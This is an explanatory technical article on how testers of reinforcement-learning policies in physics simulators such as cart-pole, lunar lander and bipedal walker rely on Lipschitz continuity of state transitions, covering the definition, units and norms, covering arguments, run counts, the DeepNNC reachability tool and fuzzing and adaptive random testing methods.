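# Lipschitz continuity of state transitions as an assumption in testing reinforcement-learning policies in physics simulators

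## What is tested, and what Lipschitz continuity means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Engineers do much of the training and testing in physics simulators, where crashes do no damage. Nobody can run every test, so conclusions about the untried cases usually rest on some assumption about the simulator. A common one is that taking the same action in two nearly identical situations leads to two nearly identical next situations, with the difference growing by at most a fixed factor in a single step. Mathematicians call this property Lipschitz continuity.

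### Policies, episodes and test cases

A simulator's state is the list of numbers that fixes the simulated world: positions, velocities, angles and so on. An action is something the program can do in that state, such as pushing left. The transition function, written f(s, a), gives the next state from the present state s and the action a, and the policy is the learned rule that chooses the action. According to the *Basic Usage* guide for Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulators, a "reset" command sets up a start and returns the first observation. The policy then chooses an action and a "step" command carries it out, and this repeats until the episode (one run from start to finish) is over. Once the policy is fixed, the next state depends only on the present state s and can be written f(s, policy(s)). The simulator and policy together are called the closed loop.

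Testing a policy means choosing a starting state, running the policy and simulator in a closed loop, and judging the outcome. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) define a test case as an initial configuration of the simulator, not an input to the policy's neural network. They change nothing after the first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. The run passes or fails according to a rule about states. They run every test case with the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, so the same start always gives the same run.

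### Three simulators

Cart-pole, lunar lander and bipedal walker are small problems that researchers still use as standard benchmarks. For example, Lin and Chen (2026) run all three in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*.

In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a pole stands on a free hinge on top of a cart that rolls along a frictionless track. To keep the pole up, the policy must push the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The run fails if the pole leans more than 12° from upright or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, and it passes if neither happens within 500 steps. By default, all four state values start within 0.05 of zero. Lin and colleagues widen the starting range to ±0.9 for the cart's position and ±0.3 for its velocity,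 and start the pole within 3° of upright, turning at no more than 2° per second.

The craft in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push and should settle on a landing pad. It can fire its main engine, fire its left or right orientation engine, or do nothing. The policy receives eight numbers: two coordinates, two velocities, the angle, the angular velocity, and for each leg a flag that is 1 when the leg touches the ground. The policy loses 100 points for a crash and gains 100 for a safe landing. The episode also ends if the craft drifts off the side of the screen. In Lin and colleagues' work, a test case consists only of the initial push, given as two force components, each between −1500 and 1500. A run passes only if the craft lands safely on the pad.

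In Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, a two-legged robot has to cross slightly uneven ground or, in the "hardcore" version, ladders, stumps and pitfalls. An action sets four motor speeds, one for each hip and knee, each to any value from −1 to 1. The policy receives 24 numbers, of which ten are distance readings from a simulated laser rangefinder and the rest describe the motion of the hull, the joints and leg contact. The robot fails if its hull touches the ground.

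The walker's 24 numbers are an observation, not the full state, because they contain no coordinates. Two walkers at different places on the track can produce the same 24 numbers and then meet different ground. The distance between their observations would start at zero and then grow, which no Lipschitz constant allows, because any multiple of zero is zero. The lander has the same problem when the user turns on its optional wind, because the wind depends on a random offset that is not included in the policy's observation. Any claim that the transition function is Lipschitz must therefore be about the whole simulator state, including hidden variables.

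### The inequality

A transition function is Lipschitz continuous in the state if there is a finite number L such that, for every pair of states s₁ and s₂ and every action a,

distance( f(s₁, a), f(s₂, a) ) ≤ L × distance( s₁, s₂ ).

The one-step constant is the smallest L that satisfies the definition. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) writes it as the least upper bound, over all actions and all pairs of distinct states, of the distance between the two states after the step divided by their distance before it. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a deterministic transition function has one such constant for all actions. The same definition applies to a whole episode, treated as a map from the starting state to whatever quantity the tester judges at the end. The smallest constant for that map is the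 run constant K.

For example, the state of a trolley coasting along a straight track is its position p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second. Each simulator step covers a tenth of a second, so p becomes p + 0.1v and v stays the same. The distance between two states is the larger of their differences in position and velocity. If two trolleys start a distance δ apart, then after one step their velocities still differ by at most δ and their positions by at most δ + 0.1δ, so the distance grows by a factor of at most 1.1. A trolley that starts δ ahead of another and δ faster reaches that factor exactly, so the Lipschitz constant L is 1.1.

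Lipschitz continuity is a stronger condition than ordinary continuity. The square root function is continuous at zero, but it is not Lipschitz continuous near zero. Between 0 and 0.0001, its output changes by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in the input. Between 0 and 0.000001, the factor is 1,000, and it keeps growing as the interval shrinks, so no fixed L can bound it. A tester who knew only that a simulator was continuous would know that sufficiently close starting states give close results, but not how close the starting states must be.

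A function can be Lipschitz without being differentiable everywhere. The absolute value |x| has a corner at zero and no derivative there, but two outputs are never further apart than their inputs, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1. A simulator's transitions can therefore have corners and still satisfy the assumption. The function x² is differentiable everywhere but has no single Lipschitz constant that works for all inputs. Because x² − y² equals (x + y)(x − y), the constant is 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 20 on the interval from −10 to 10, and it grows without limit as the interval widens. Functions like this are called locally Lipschitz, which means they have a finite constant on each bounded region. This matters for cart-pole, where the episode ends if position or angle leaves its range but Gymnasium sets no limit on either velocity. A Lipschitz constant for a rule that contains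 a squared velocity needs a stated limit on that velocity.

A function has no finite Lipschitz constant on any region containing a jump, however small the region. A jump is a place where inputs arbitrarily close together give outputs a fixed distance apart. For example, a function that is 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards has no finite constant on any interval that crosses zero. In simulators, the usual cause is contact between bodies. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), whose guarantees rest on smoothness assumptions, states that contact can violate global Lipschitz continuity. The remaining options are to stay within regions where a local constant exists or to accept guarantees that hold only piecewise.

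### Units and norms

The trolley's constant of 1.1 depends partly on the choice of units. If position is recorded in centimetres while velocity stays in metres per second, the update becomes p + 10v and, by the same reasoning as before, L is 11. With position in kilometres, L is 1.0001. The trolley's motion is the same in every case. If position is in centimetres and velocity in centimetres per second, the factor of 100 cancels and L is 1.1 again, so L depends on the scale of the state variables relative to one another.

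The norm, the rule that turns several differences into one distance, has a milder effect here. Under Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), the trolley's constant in metres is about 1.05 instead of 1.1. For a state with finitely many numbers, distances under any two norms differ by at most a fixed factor, and the same is true for any two choices of units. Changing the norm or the units therefore can't make a Lipschitz function non-Lipschitz or hide a jump. It changes only the size of L, which a tester needs in order to know how far a result extends.

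Published simulators do not always use consistent units. Gymnasium lists this as a known bug in its lunar lander. The observed angular velocity is in units of 0.4 radians per second, and the horizontal and vertical coordinates have different scale factors, 10 and about 6.7. A distance computed directly from the observed values depends on these arbitrary scales. One remedy is to standardise the variables. In a drone-control problem, the 2025 paper *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* rescales states and actions so that variables on large physical scales do not dominate the distance. The resulting constant is easier to interpret, but it depends on the rescaling, so comparing it with a constant from another paper means little.

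### When the next state is random

Some simulators choose part of the next state at random, so the same state and action can lead to different next states. The definition then needs a distance between two probability distributions over next states, usually the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, with more sand where a next state is more likely, this is the least average distance the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other, which is why it is also called the "Earth Mover's distance". A random simulator is Lipschitz if, for any states s₁ and s₂ and the same action, the distance between the two distributions is at most L times the distance from s₁ to s₂. Without randomness, each distribution puts all its probability on a single state, and the condition reduces to the original inequality.

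Asadi and colleagues use an example to show why other measures work badly. One process moves the state up or down by an amount c₁, with equal chances, and another does the same with c₂. The Wasserstein distance between the results is the difference between c₁ and c₂, so it shrinks as the two amounts get closer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite unless the amounts are equal. Total variation, which compares the probabilities assigned to each outcome, takes its maximum value of 1 whenever the results do not overlap, however close they are. Under total variation, even a simulator that left every state unchanged would fail to be Lipschitz, because the distance between any two distinct points would be 1.

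Lipschitz continuity of a random simulator does not guarantee that single runs from nearby states stay close. Suppose the state s lies between 0 and 1, and the next state is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. The next-state distributions from 0.50 and 0.51 differ by 0.01 of probability, which has to move a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 and L is 1. Now fix the seed so that the random draw is 0.505, and let the next state be 1 if the draw is below s. The start at 0.50 goes to 0 and the start at 0.51 goes to 1. Lin and colleagues run their tests under a fixed seed, which makes the simulator an ordinary function, and in this example that function has a jump even though the average behaviour is smooth. In the other direction, Asadi and colleagues treat randomness as a draw from a set of deterministic functions, with probabilities that do not depend on the state, and prove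 that a Lipschitz constant that holds for every function in the set also holds for the random simulator.

### Four properties with similar names

Papers on reinforcement learning use "Lipschitz" to describe several parts of the problem, and a result about one part does not apply to the others.

| Property | What differs at the start | What has to stay close |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz transitions | the state, under the same action | the next state |
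| Lipschitz policy | the state | the action chosen |
| Lipschitz reward | the state, under the same action | the reward for that step |
| Lipschitz value function | the state | the expected total of future rewards |

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) defines Lipschitz continuity separately for the policy and the simulator. The distinction matters for cart-pole, where a deterministic policy that uses both actions must switch between them somewhere. Arbitrarily close states on either side of the switch receive opposite pushes, so the policy is discontinuous there even if the transition function is continuous.

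How the properties fit together is clearest in a result from Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Let the transitions have constant L with respect to the state and M with respect to the action, and let the policy have constant P. Two states a distance d apart lead to actions at most P·d apart. The next states then differ by at most L·d on account of the states and M·P·d on account of the actions, which makes L + P·M a constant for the closed loop. Let the reward have constants R and R′ for state and action, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks each later reward. The value function is then Lipschitz with constant

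(R + P·R′) / (1 − γ(L + P·M)),

provided that γ(L + P·M) is below 1. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* needs a similar condition, γL below 1, for the value of acting optimally.

The condition is strict. With γ = 0.99, the closed-loop constant must stay below about 1.01, and the coasting trolley's is 1.1. Its value function can still be Lipschitz. If the reward falls by one point for each metre from the origin, the gap between two trolleys grows only linearly with time while the discount shrinks geometrically, so the value function has a finite Lipschitz constant of 1,090. The trolley even meets the condition if its position is measured in kilometres. Failing the condition therefore doesn't show that the value function isn't Lipschitz. The constants can also differ widely within one system. For its drone controller, *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction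 in Adversarial Environments* estimates 0.505 for the reward, 1.420 for the transitions and 6.047 for the learned value estimate.

Smooth transitions also don't guarantee a smooth score. Cart-pole gives a reward of one point per step, so with a deterministic policy and no discounting, the total is a whole number. As the starting state changes gradually, the total either stays the same or jumps by at least one point.

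Assumptions with similar names can mean different things. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) assumes a "Lipschitz-continuous transition", which limits how far the distributions of visited states drift apart when one simulator replaces another. Its "Lipschitz-continuous policy" assumption likewise compares two policies. A tester has to bound how much two runs from nearby starting states can differ in the same simulator under the same policy, and neither assumption provides that bound.

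## Why a tester needs the assumption: from the runs made to the runs not made

Even after a thousand passing runs, a tester doesn't know how the policy behaves from the starting states in between. To conclude anything about those states, the tester has to add an assumption. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) survey methods that prove properties of a system from a finite set of recorded data. They group the guarantees by whether they rest on statistics, Lipschitz continuity or other known structure, such as monotonicity, where raising an input never lowers the output. A Lipschitz guarantee can cover every permitted starting state, with no allowance for the chance of an unlucky sample.

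### The covering argument

Suppose each run has a safety margin, a number that is positive if the run passed and increases with how far the run stayed from failure. The argument then has four premises.

1. If two starting states are a distance d apart, their margins differ by at most K·d, where K is the run constant.
2. The tester knows K, or knows a number that K does not exceed.
3. Every permitted starting state lies within a distance r of one that the tester has run.
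4. Every run the tester made kept a margin above K·r.

Every permitted start that nobody has run is within r of a tested start (premise 3), so the two margins differ by at most K·r (premise 1). The tested run had more margin than that, so the untested run still has a positive margin and passes. If K is 10 and r is 0.01, a tested margin of 0.12 guarantees a margin of at least 0.02 at every permitted start within r of the tested one.

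By the same reasoning, if a run passes with margin m, every run that starts less than m/K away also passes, where K is the Lipschitz constant. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) uses this radius for a single step of a learned policy, dividing the constraint margin by the Lipschitz constant. The radius is conservative because K is set by the most sensitive part of the system, and most other parts may be much less sensitive.

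Likewise, if a run fails by more than K·r, every run that starts within r of its starting state also fails.

### Why a pass is not enough

The argument needs a margin because a pass/fail verdict, scored as 1 or 0, can't satisfy premise 1. If the permitted starts form one connected range and some pass while others fail, the verdict jumps somewhere in that range and has no finite K. Assuming a finite K would therefore mean assuming that all starts pass or all fail, which leaves almost nothing to test.

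Cart-pole's reward also doesn't measure how close a successful run came to failing. Lin and colleagues point out that all successful cart-pole tests return exactly the same reward, so a run in which the pole hardly moved scores the same as one in which it leaned to within a fraction of a degree of the limit.

A tester can compute a margin from the requirement itself. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) does this with signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements about how quantities behave over time. If a quantity must stay above 3 and its value is 5, the margin at that moment is 2. When two requirements must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of the two. When a requirement must always hold, the margin for the run is the lowest value it reaches during the run.

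In cart-pole, measuring each margin as a fraction of its limit makes degrees and track units comparable. Suppose the pole leans at most 9° of the permitted 12° and the cart moves at most 1.2 of the permitted 2.4 units from the center. The two margins are 0.25 and 0.5, and the run's margin is the smaller, 0.25. A minimum, whether over the two margins or over time, never changes by more than the input that changes most. So if both fractions, at every step of the run, change by at most K times the change in the starting state, the run's margin does too.

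Gymnasium ends a cart-pole episode as soon as it breaks a limit, so the recorded margin of a failed run is only the overshoot in the last step. To use the mirror result, a tester has to keep the simulation running and measure how far the system goes past the limit. For lunar lander, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues require the craft to keep its tilt within a limit and to stay close to the landing target as it descends. This gives a usable margin, but it differs from Lin and colleagues' requirement that the craft land safely on the pad, so a guarantee about one does not carry over to the other.

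### What the premises demand

Premise 1 is about the closed loop over a whole episode, so a Lipschitz constant for the transition function alone is not enough. The policy also reacts to the changed state, and the gap between two runs can grow at every step, so K tends to rise with episode length.

Premise 2 matters because knowing that some finite K exists, without knowing how large it might be, does not help after any finite number of runs. Whatever margins the tester has observed, a Lipschitz function that drops steeply enough can match all of them and still fall below zero between two tested starts. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) likewise notes that sample-based safety proofs typically need prior knowledge such as Lipschitz constants, and that guarantees this strong are generally infeasible where those constants are unknown.

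Overestimating the Lipschitz constant K requires extra runs, but underestimating it may make the guarantee false.

The tester controls premise 3 by choosing where to run. An evenly spaced grid satisfies it by construction, whereas random draws leave gaps of unpredictable size. Premise 4 is the only one the tester can confirm from the runs.

### The number of runs

Lin and colleagues' cart-pole test cases consist of four numbers. If the tester rescales each number's range to 0–1, the permitted starts form a four-dimensional cube of side 1. Suppose every run has a margin just over 0.05 and K is 10. Each run then rules out failure from any start within 0.005 of its own. In the maximum norm, which takes the largest of the four differences as the distance, those starts fill a small cube of side 0.01. Filling the large cube takes 100 small cubes along each side, so the tester needs 100⁴, or 100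 million, runs.

If K is 100 instead, the radius shrinks to 0.0005 and the total rises to a trillion runs. At 500 steps per run and a million simulator steps per second, the first set of runs takes about 14 hours and the second about 16 years.

If the tester assumes that K is 10 and makes the 100 million runs, but the true constant is 100, the margins rule out failure in only one ten-thousandth of the cube.

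The number of runs also depends on the norm. With Euclidean distance and the same K of 10, an even grid needs spacing of 0.005 instead of 0.01, because the corners of each small cube must also lie within the radius, and this brings the total to 1.6 billion runs. For a bounded region of any shape, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the standard bound that at most (2D/r)^d Euclidean balls of radius r are needed to cover a region of diameter D in d dimensions.

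In every version, the number of dimensions is in the exponent. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which certifies controllers from samples, also reports that its bound grows exponentially with the state's dimension.

The dimension that matters to a tester is the number of quantities the test case varies, which may be far smaller than the number in the simulator's state. Lin and colleagues' lunar lander tests vary only the two components of the initial push. These tests would take 10,000 runs at a radius of 0.005 and a million at 0.0005. Lunar lander would need relatively few runs if premise 1 held for it, but that is doubtful because the craft has to touch the ground.

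### DeepNNC: proving the premise and placing the runs

An even grid places most of its runs where they are least useful. In four dimensions, a run with margin 0.5 clears 10,000 times the volume that a run with margin 0.05 does, so a tester can space runs widely where margins are large and closely where they are small. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) built a tool called DeepNNC on this idea and proved a version of premise 1 in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*.

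The theorem applies to a physical system, which control engineers call the plant, steered by a neural network. The network reads the state at regular intervals and holds its command constant between readings. If the plant's equations and the network are both Lipschitz, then the state at any later time is a Lipschitz function of the starting state.

The proof follows two runs through one control interval. Let Lₓ and Lᵤ be the constants of the plant's rate of change with respect to state and command, and let Lₙ be the network's constant. If the two runs begin the interval a distance δ apart, their commands differ by at most Lₙ·δ. Their rates of change then differ by at most LᵤLₙ·δ on account of the commands, plus Lₓ times the present gap on account of the states. Adding this up over a time t gives

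gap(t) ≤ (1 + LᵤLₙt)·δ + Lₓ × (the integral of the gap from 0 to t).

The gap appears on both sides, so it feeds its own growth. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about quantities of this kind, turns the statement into an explicit bound:

gap(t) ≤ (1 + LᵤLₙt)·e^(Lₓt)·δ.

For example, with Lₓ = 2, Lᵤ = 1, Lₙ = 5 and an interval of 0.02 seconds, the gap grows by a factor of at most about 1.145. The proof repeats this step for each interval and multiplies the factors.

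The theorem covers networks built from the usual components, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, when their output goes to the plant as a continuous command. The bipedal walker's motor speeds are such commands, though its contact with the ground raises a separate question about continuity. The theorem does not cover a cart-pole policy that picks one of two pushes, because that policy is not continuous.

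DeepNNC then looks for the lowest and highest values that each state variable can take at a chosen time. If the resulting range of states contains no dangerous ones, the system passes. The search uses Lipschitzian optimisation, which is simplest when only one starting quantity varies.

Suppose K = 10 for the margin, and the tester has run the starts 0 and 0.1 and found margins of 0.3 and 0.1. The margin can fall by at most 10 per unit of distance from each end. The two steepest possible descents meet at 0.06, where the margin could be as low as −0.3, so the tester runs that start next. If the margin there is 0.35, the lowest possible margin on either side is 0.025, and three runs have shown that the margin is positive throughout the interval. An even grid based on the lowest margin, 0.1, would need at least five runs. The search always splits the interval with the lowest possible value, and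 it stops when that value is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value seen.

When there are several starting quantities, DeepNNC nests the searches, so each trial value of the first quantity requires a complete search over the others. Zhang and colleagues name the number of input dimensions as one of the two main influences on efficiency.

The other influence is the Lipschitz constant, and here the guarantee is weaker than it appears from the theorem. The search estimates the constant by multiplying the steepest slope seen between neighbouring runs by a factor above 1, rather than using the constant from the proof. This estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many runs, but it may not after a finite number. Zhang and colleagues also prove that stopping the search at any moment still gives a safe overestimate of the reachable states, but the proof holds only if the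 estimate is at least as large as the true constant.

The 2023 experiments compared DeepNNC with tools published between 2019 and 2021. DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds on six benchmark systems, each with four types of network. One of those tools, ReachNN*, took between 5 seconds and 3.7 hours on the cases it could handle. On average, DeepNNC was 768 times faster than ReachNN*, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 37 times faster than Sherlock.

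Its estimates were also tighter than the rivals', but some were still loose. On one benchmark the estimated region had an area of 3.5, against 1.7 for the region spanned by 1,000 simulated runs. On another the areas were 7.8 and 0.3. A harder case was an aeroplane with twelve state variables, six of which could start anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues analysed only starts with all six between 0.9 and 1, a millionth of the volume, and found the controller unsafe there.

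*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) had already avoided guessing the constant by computing a proven upper bound on it for the network. The method divides the starting region into boxes and, for each box, subtracts this upper bound times half the diagonal from the value at the centre. This gives a lower bound on the values in the box. The method then splits the boxes where this lower bound is smallest and discards any that cannot contain the minimum. However, it handles closed loops only where the plant is linear.

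*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) also does without an even grid. It accepts samples in any arrangement and adds new ones where a counterexample is still possible. This takes fewer samples than even spacing but still relies on Lipschitz bounds. The method is meant to prove that a system settles to a resting state, which is a different question from whether a run passes.

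### From starting states to masses and forces

A tester may also want to know whether a policy still works if the cart is heavier or the motor stronger than in training. The covering argument also applies here if the tester adds the physical parameters to the test case as extra coordinates. Premise 1 must then hold for them too, so a small change in mass can produce only a proportionately small change in the margin.

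Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove such a result in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, which studies a four-legged robot that must avoid obstacles while carrying unknown loads over floors of unknown friction. They write the next state as the present state plus a change, and assume that this change is Lipschitz in the state and parameters together, with constant L. If two runs start from the same state with parameters a distance p apart, the gap between their states is initially zero. Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 + L and adds at most L·p, so after t steps the gap is at most ((1 + L)^t − 1)·p. With L = 0.01 and 500 steps, this bound is about 144p.

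Their safety value discounts later events by a factor γ per step. They require γ(1 + L) < 1 for episodes of unlimited length, much like the condition for a Lipschitz value function.

The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the robot's closed loop is Lipschitz. The assumption is hard to justify for a legged robot, because its feet constantly gain and lose contact with the ground. Zhong and colleagues apply the idea in training by penalising large network weights, to keep the policy from reacting too sharply to its inputs.

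The most direct evidence on cart-pole and lunar lander comes from two studies of how much change controllers tolerate. In the 2023 study, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues define a controller's robustness as the largest set of parameter values for which every possible run meets the requirement. Computing that set is intractable, so they search for small changes that cause a failure. They choose parameter values in an outer search and, for each choice, use an inner search to look for the run with the lowest margin. In their opening example, a controller keeps the pole up with a push of 10 newtons but not with a push of 20.

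The tests compared learned controllers with conventional ones under randomly drawn parameter changes, in three batches of 100. The learned cart-pole controller failed for 66 of the 300 changes and the conventional one for 27. For lunar lander, the counts were 99 and 73.

They also mapped the lowest margin over a 20-by-20 grid of parameter settings. As conditions worsened, the margin often declined smoothly under conventional controllers but tended to drop more abruptly under learned ones. Under the learned cart-pole controller, it fluctuated locally. They suggest that designers should aim for controllers that degrade gradually, and name Lipschitz continuity as a property that might capture this. Because they treat it as a goal for learned controllers, a tester cannot assume that a given controller already meets it.

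Their maps also show how much premise 4 requires. If both parameter ranges run from 0 to 1, a 20-by-20 grid leaves points up to 0.025 from the nearest tested setting in the maximum norm. With K = 10, only cells with a margin above 0.25 can be declared free of failures. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the inner search may also miss the worst run. The true margin is then lower than the map shows.

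Without a known K, random testing can miss failures, as it did with another of the tested systems, a conventional adaptive cruise control. Two of the three random batches contained no failures, and the other contained one. A guided search with the same budget found at least one failing setting every time. A tester who ran only the two batches without failures would have seen 200 passes and no sign that the system can fail.

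In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) improved the search by also comparing the worst run under changed parameters with the worst run under the original ones. Distances are normalised, with the original parameters at zero. The nearest failure was at 0.256 for cart-pole and 0.020 for lunar lander. An existing single-layer search tool found no lunar lander failures.

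Such failures also give a lower bound on K. The lowest margin for the lander falls from m at the original settings to zero or below within a distance of 0.020, so K must be at least 50m. For cart-pole, the lower bound is only about 4m. The search cannot supply the upper bound on K that premise 2 requires.

Each parameter that varies adds another dimension. In the 2023 study, the cart's mass, the pole's mass, the pole's length and the force can vary. A grid over these four parameters and the four starting values, with 100 points along each dimension, has 10¹⁶ test cases.

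### How papers justify the assumption

Some verification papers state the assumption explicitly. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (2026) lists "Known Lipschitz Bounds" as an assumption. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and gives a formula for one class of systems. However, the formula depends on the safety certificate, which can't be found without the constant. The paper's alternative is to estimate the constant from data.

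*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) also states that its safety guarantees depend on an overestimate of the smallest valid Lipschitz constant, here for the error of a learned model. It obtains the overestimate statistically, so the guarantees hold only with a chosen probability.

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that in continuous control, Lipschitz continuity follows from the laws of motion. This argument is good when forces vary smoothly and speeds stay bounded, but it does not cover collisions. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021) uses Lipschitz dynamics to derive a property it needs, and adds that the property "may still hold" for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. A tester using a simulator with contact still has to check whether it does.

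*Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) makes the assumption because its proof needs it. The paper compares policies that may never choose the same action, and it can bound the difference in their results only if close states and actions lead to close next states. This need is not evidence that a given simulator satisfies the assumption.

*HG2P* (2024) gives the weakest justification. It notes that states and actions are continuous in many real problems and concludes that "Naturally, the Lipschitz assumptions hold." But continuous states and actions do not guarantee Lipschitz transitions. A ball's height and velocity are continuous quantities, yet its velocity can reverse in a single simulator step when it hits the floor.

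A tester can also estimate the Lipschitz constant from measurements. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* pairs each sampled state and action with a close neighbour and compares the outcomes. Its estimate for the transitions was 1.420 in normal conditions and 1.094 in adversarial ones. Both figures describe only the states the drone visited, so neither is an upper bound for the simulator.

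Test problems can also be designed to have Lipschitz-continuous transitions. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs artificial problems in which a linear function of the action is added to the current state and the sum is passed through a triangle wave to give the next state. The wave's slope is always 2 or −2, so under the same action the gap between two states at most doubles in a step. The wave turns a state back when it reaches the edge of its range, which avoids the jump that wrapping it round to the opposite edge would create.

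## Do failures cluster? Test generators that expect nearby starts to behave alike

Most testers want to find failures quickly rather than prove that every start passes. A looser form of the assumption is enough for finding failures, namely that a start close to a failing one will probably fail too. Testers can use it without knowing K. If the looser assumption is wrong for some simulator, they waste runs, whereas an underestimated K can make a proof false.

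Test generators use the expectation that nearby starts behave alike in two opposite ways. Adaptive random testing picks new starts far from those that have passed, while fuzzers make small changes to starts that look promising.

### Spreading tests out

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces the technique, which dates from 2001, to reports from several independent groups that the inputs on which a program fails tend to form connected regions. This means the neighbours of a passing input mostly pass too, so an input far from every passed test is more likely to fail than one close to a passed test.

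In the original version, the tester keeps a list of the tests that have passed, draws several random candidates, and measures how far each candidate is from its nearest neighbour on the list. The tester then runs the candidate with the largest distance. If 0.2 and 0.7 have passed and the candidates are 0.3 and 0.95, the distances are 0.1 and 0.25, so the tester runs 0.95.

*Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) uses the term "failure-based testing" for methods that choose tests using information about the shape, number or location of failure regions. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes three common patterns of failing inputs. A block pattern is one or a few compact regions, a strip pattern is long and narrow, and a point pattern is scattered. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier studies found block and strip patterns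 more often than point patterns. Those studies examined ordinary software, so they are weak evidence about a policy in a physics simulator.

If the safety margin is a Lipschitz function of the start with constant K, failures must cluster to some extent, because every start within m/K of one that fails by m also fails. But the region this guarantees can be tiny. For example, in a four-dimensional test range with each dimension scaled to 0–1 and distances in the maximum norm, a failure by 0.2 guarantees a cube of failures around it. If K is 10, the cube has side 0.04 and fills less than three millionths of the range. If K is 1, it has side 0.4 and fills 2.6%. Spreading tests out saves many runs only when failure regions are large compared with the gaps between tests, so the method works better when K is small, even though the tester never uses K.

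### Changing promising starts slightly

A fuzzer keeps a pool of starts, known as seeds. It picks a seed, changes it a little and runs the policy from the result. MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang introduced in *MDPFuzz* (2022), picks seeds by a sensitivity score. It runs the policy from a seed S and from a copy shifted by a small random amount Δ, and computes

sensitivity = | return from S − return from S + Δ | / ‖Δ‖,

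where the return is the total reward and ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the shift. A seed with twice the sensitivity is twice as likely to be picked.

The sensitivity is the difference in return between two starts divided by the distance between them. The Lipschitz constant of the return, as opposed to the margin, is the least upper bound of this ratio over all pairs of starts, so the sensitivity of one pair is a lower bound on that constant. Pang and colleagues use it only as a sign that a seed may lead to varied behaviour. A high sensitivity can come from a steep slope or from a jump. If one cart-pole run scores 500 and its shifted copy scores 300, the sensitivity is 20,000 for a shift of 0.01 and 200,000 for a shift of 0.001, whereas it is zero if both runs pass.

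MDPFuzz keeps a changed start in the pool if it yields a lower return than the seed it came from. For coverage guidance, it also keeps a changed start if the run passed through unfamiliar states, which it identifies with a statistical model of the states seen so far.

CureFuzz, presented in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), measures the distance between the final states of the two runs without dividing by the size of the shift. It adds bonuses for a low return and for novelty. For the low-return bonus, He and colleagues explicitly assume that changing a start from which the policy does badly is more likely to cause a crash.

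Fuzzers therefore need both connected failure regions and a score that gets gradually worse on the way to a failure. A Lipschitz margin would help. A seed with a margin above K·δ cannot fail after a change of size δ, so the fuzzer should use its runs on seeds with small margins. In practice, fuzzers mostly use the return as their score. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) uses it because a pass/fail verdict doesn't show how close a run came to failing. In cart-pole, the return doesn't show this either, because it is the same for every passing run.

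### How soon each method finds a failure

Lin and colleagues compared both approaches on well-trained policies. Their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), extends adaptive random testing by trying the hardest starts first. It works one dimension at a time, choosing the value farthest from its nearest earlier test, because finding the farthest point in many dimensions at once is computationally hard. On a line from 0 to 1 with tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test goes near 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that goes near 0.5.

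A point at the edge of the range has neighbours on only one side, so this procedure favours edges. In cart-pole and lunar lander, the hardest starts are at the edges, where speeds are highest and pushes are strongest.

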